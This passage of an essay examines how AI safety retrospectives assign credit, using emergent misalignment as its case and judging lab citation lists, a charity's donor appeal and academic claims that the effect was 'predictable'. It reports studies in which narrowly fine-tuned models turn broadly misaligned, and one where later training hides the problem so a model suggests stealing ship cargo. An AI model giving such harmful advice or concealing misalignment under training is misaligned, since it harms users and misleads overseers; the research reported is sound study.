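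The two lists cover different topics, though the difference between them resembles the invented example of denial. Most of the five entries on OpenAI's list concern experiments that change or measure a model's persona, while the six on Anthropic's discuss the general idea that a model simulates characters. Wang and colleagues cite nostalgebraist elsewhere in their paper for a technique they used to interpret the model's internals, so they did not object to citing forum authors in general. "Simulators" probably belonged on their list too, since their explanation relies on characters the model learned before fine-tuning. Omitting it makes their history incomplete but is weak evidence of their motive.

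The public version of Anthropic's *persona selection model* credits "ideas discussed by many others" without naming anyone in that sentence. It is less specific than the technical post but consistent with it, so the two pass the test of comparing accounts written for different audiences.

### The version for donors

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a charity that studies how to prevent conflicts and other disasters involving advanced AI that could cause vast suffering. Much of its work is abstract theory, and it asked donors for $400,000 in its appeal for 2026. If theory-focused groups always claimed later results as vindication, the charity could easily have written that it had long expected malicious AI personas.

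The appeal makes a smaller claim. It lists "the collaboration on the original emergent misalignment paper" among the charity's contributions, mentions two further papers on when the effect arises, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others did follow-up work. Readers can check the main claim against the byline of the version in *Nature*, which lists N. Warncke as second author (Nature Asia, 2026). Niels Warncke leads the charity's empirical research.

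The charity benefits from the association with a famous result, and donors can't tell from the word "collaboration" how much of the work it did. But it claims to have helped make a discovery, not to have foreseen one, and the documents support that claim.

### Academic versions and "predictable"

Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, present the history as a correction. In their account, researchers found the effect by accident, treated it as unexpected and then explained it by comparing models to people with evil personas. Li and colleagues argue instead that the effect is a predictable kind of generalisation.

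Their main experiment measured how a model represented each test question before the harmful training. They then measured the distance between this representation and the centre of the training data, which in effect shows how similar the question is to the training examples. After training, questions closer to the data drew more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. Another AI model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

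This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern. It doesn't show that anyone could have been expected to know the pattern in 2024, because Li and colleagues found it by studying models that others had already shown them how to misalign. "Predictable" can mean that a regularity exists or that somebody used it to make a forecast. Citing their paper in a retrospective to show that the result was never surprising would confuse these two meanings.

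The dispute over personas affects how much credit janus and others deserve, because they deserve more if the persona idea helped to explain emergent misalignment. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to play an evil character, the evil answers showed no relation to distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support the persona explanation. They found features inside four models that could switch misalignment on and off, searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The question is still open, and Evans told Qureshi that "we don't have a full explanation".

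Evans's account has stayed much the same with each audience, from researchers online in 2025 to podcast listeners in 2026. The summary printed with the podcast overstates it, saying that stronger models are more vulnerable to the problem than weaker ones. In the interview, Evans says that the effect of a model's strength isn't well understood, that bigger models don't seem to escape the problem, and that their misbehaviour has more serious practical effects. An editor who only wanted to save space could easily have made this change.

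### What writers of retrospectives should disclose

Writers could save their readers most of this work by publishing the full list of early claims they considered, the rule they used to choose them, and a mark for each one, including those they left out of the text. The list can go in an appendix. Without it, readers can't tell whether 75% of the early claims held up, or only 40% did and the writers left out many of the failures.

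They should also date their verdicts and say what would change them. In 2025 a writer could reasonably have reported that a little good training cures emergent misalignment. By mid-2026 Evans had found that such training often hides the problem. His group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave sensible answers to most questions, but when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. If the 2025 verdict is dated, readers can see that it was reasonable then and is out of date now.

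A disclosure of interests should cover the history as well as any recommendation that follows from it. It should include money, employment and less obvious stakes, such as having made some of the predictions or being friends with the people who did. Writers should also say whether they have told the story differently before. The change may just reflect what they have learned since, and readers will judge it more kindly if they hear about it from the writer.

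When giving credit, writers should separate the ideas they used from those they found afterwards. "We got this idea from a forum post" and "we later noticed that a forum post had said something similar" are different claims, and often only the author knows which is true. A writer who remembers that a talk changed someone's mind, but has no document showing it, should say that it is a recollection. A writer who has renamed an old idea, or who uses a term such as "agent foundations" more broadly than its first users did, should say so, and one sentence is enough.

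Laboratories have to keep some things private, such as trade secrets and details of dangerous experiments that can help people cause harm. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for such cases, so that researchers can be open about what they are withholding. Someone writing a laboratory's history could likewise state that internal messages exist, what period they cover and whether an outsider has read them.

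People who expect to write a retrospective one day can start before the events it will describe. Evans's survey took little effort, and it settled an argument that people's memories, however sincere, could not have. Theorists, laboratories and critics could write down now what they expect from the next round of experiments and what would prove them wrong, then leave the file with someone who has no stake in the answer.
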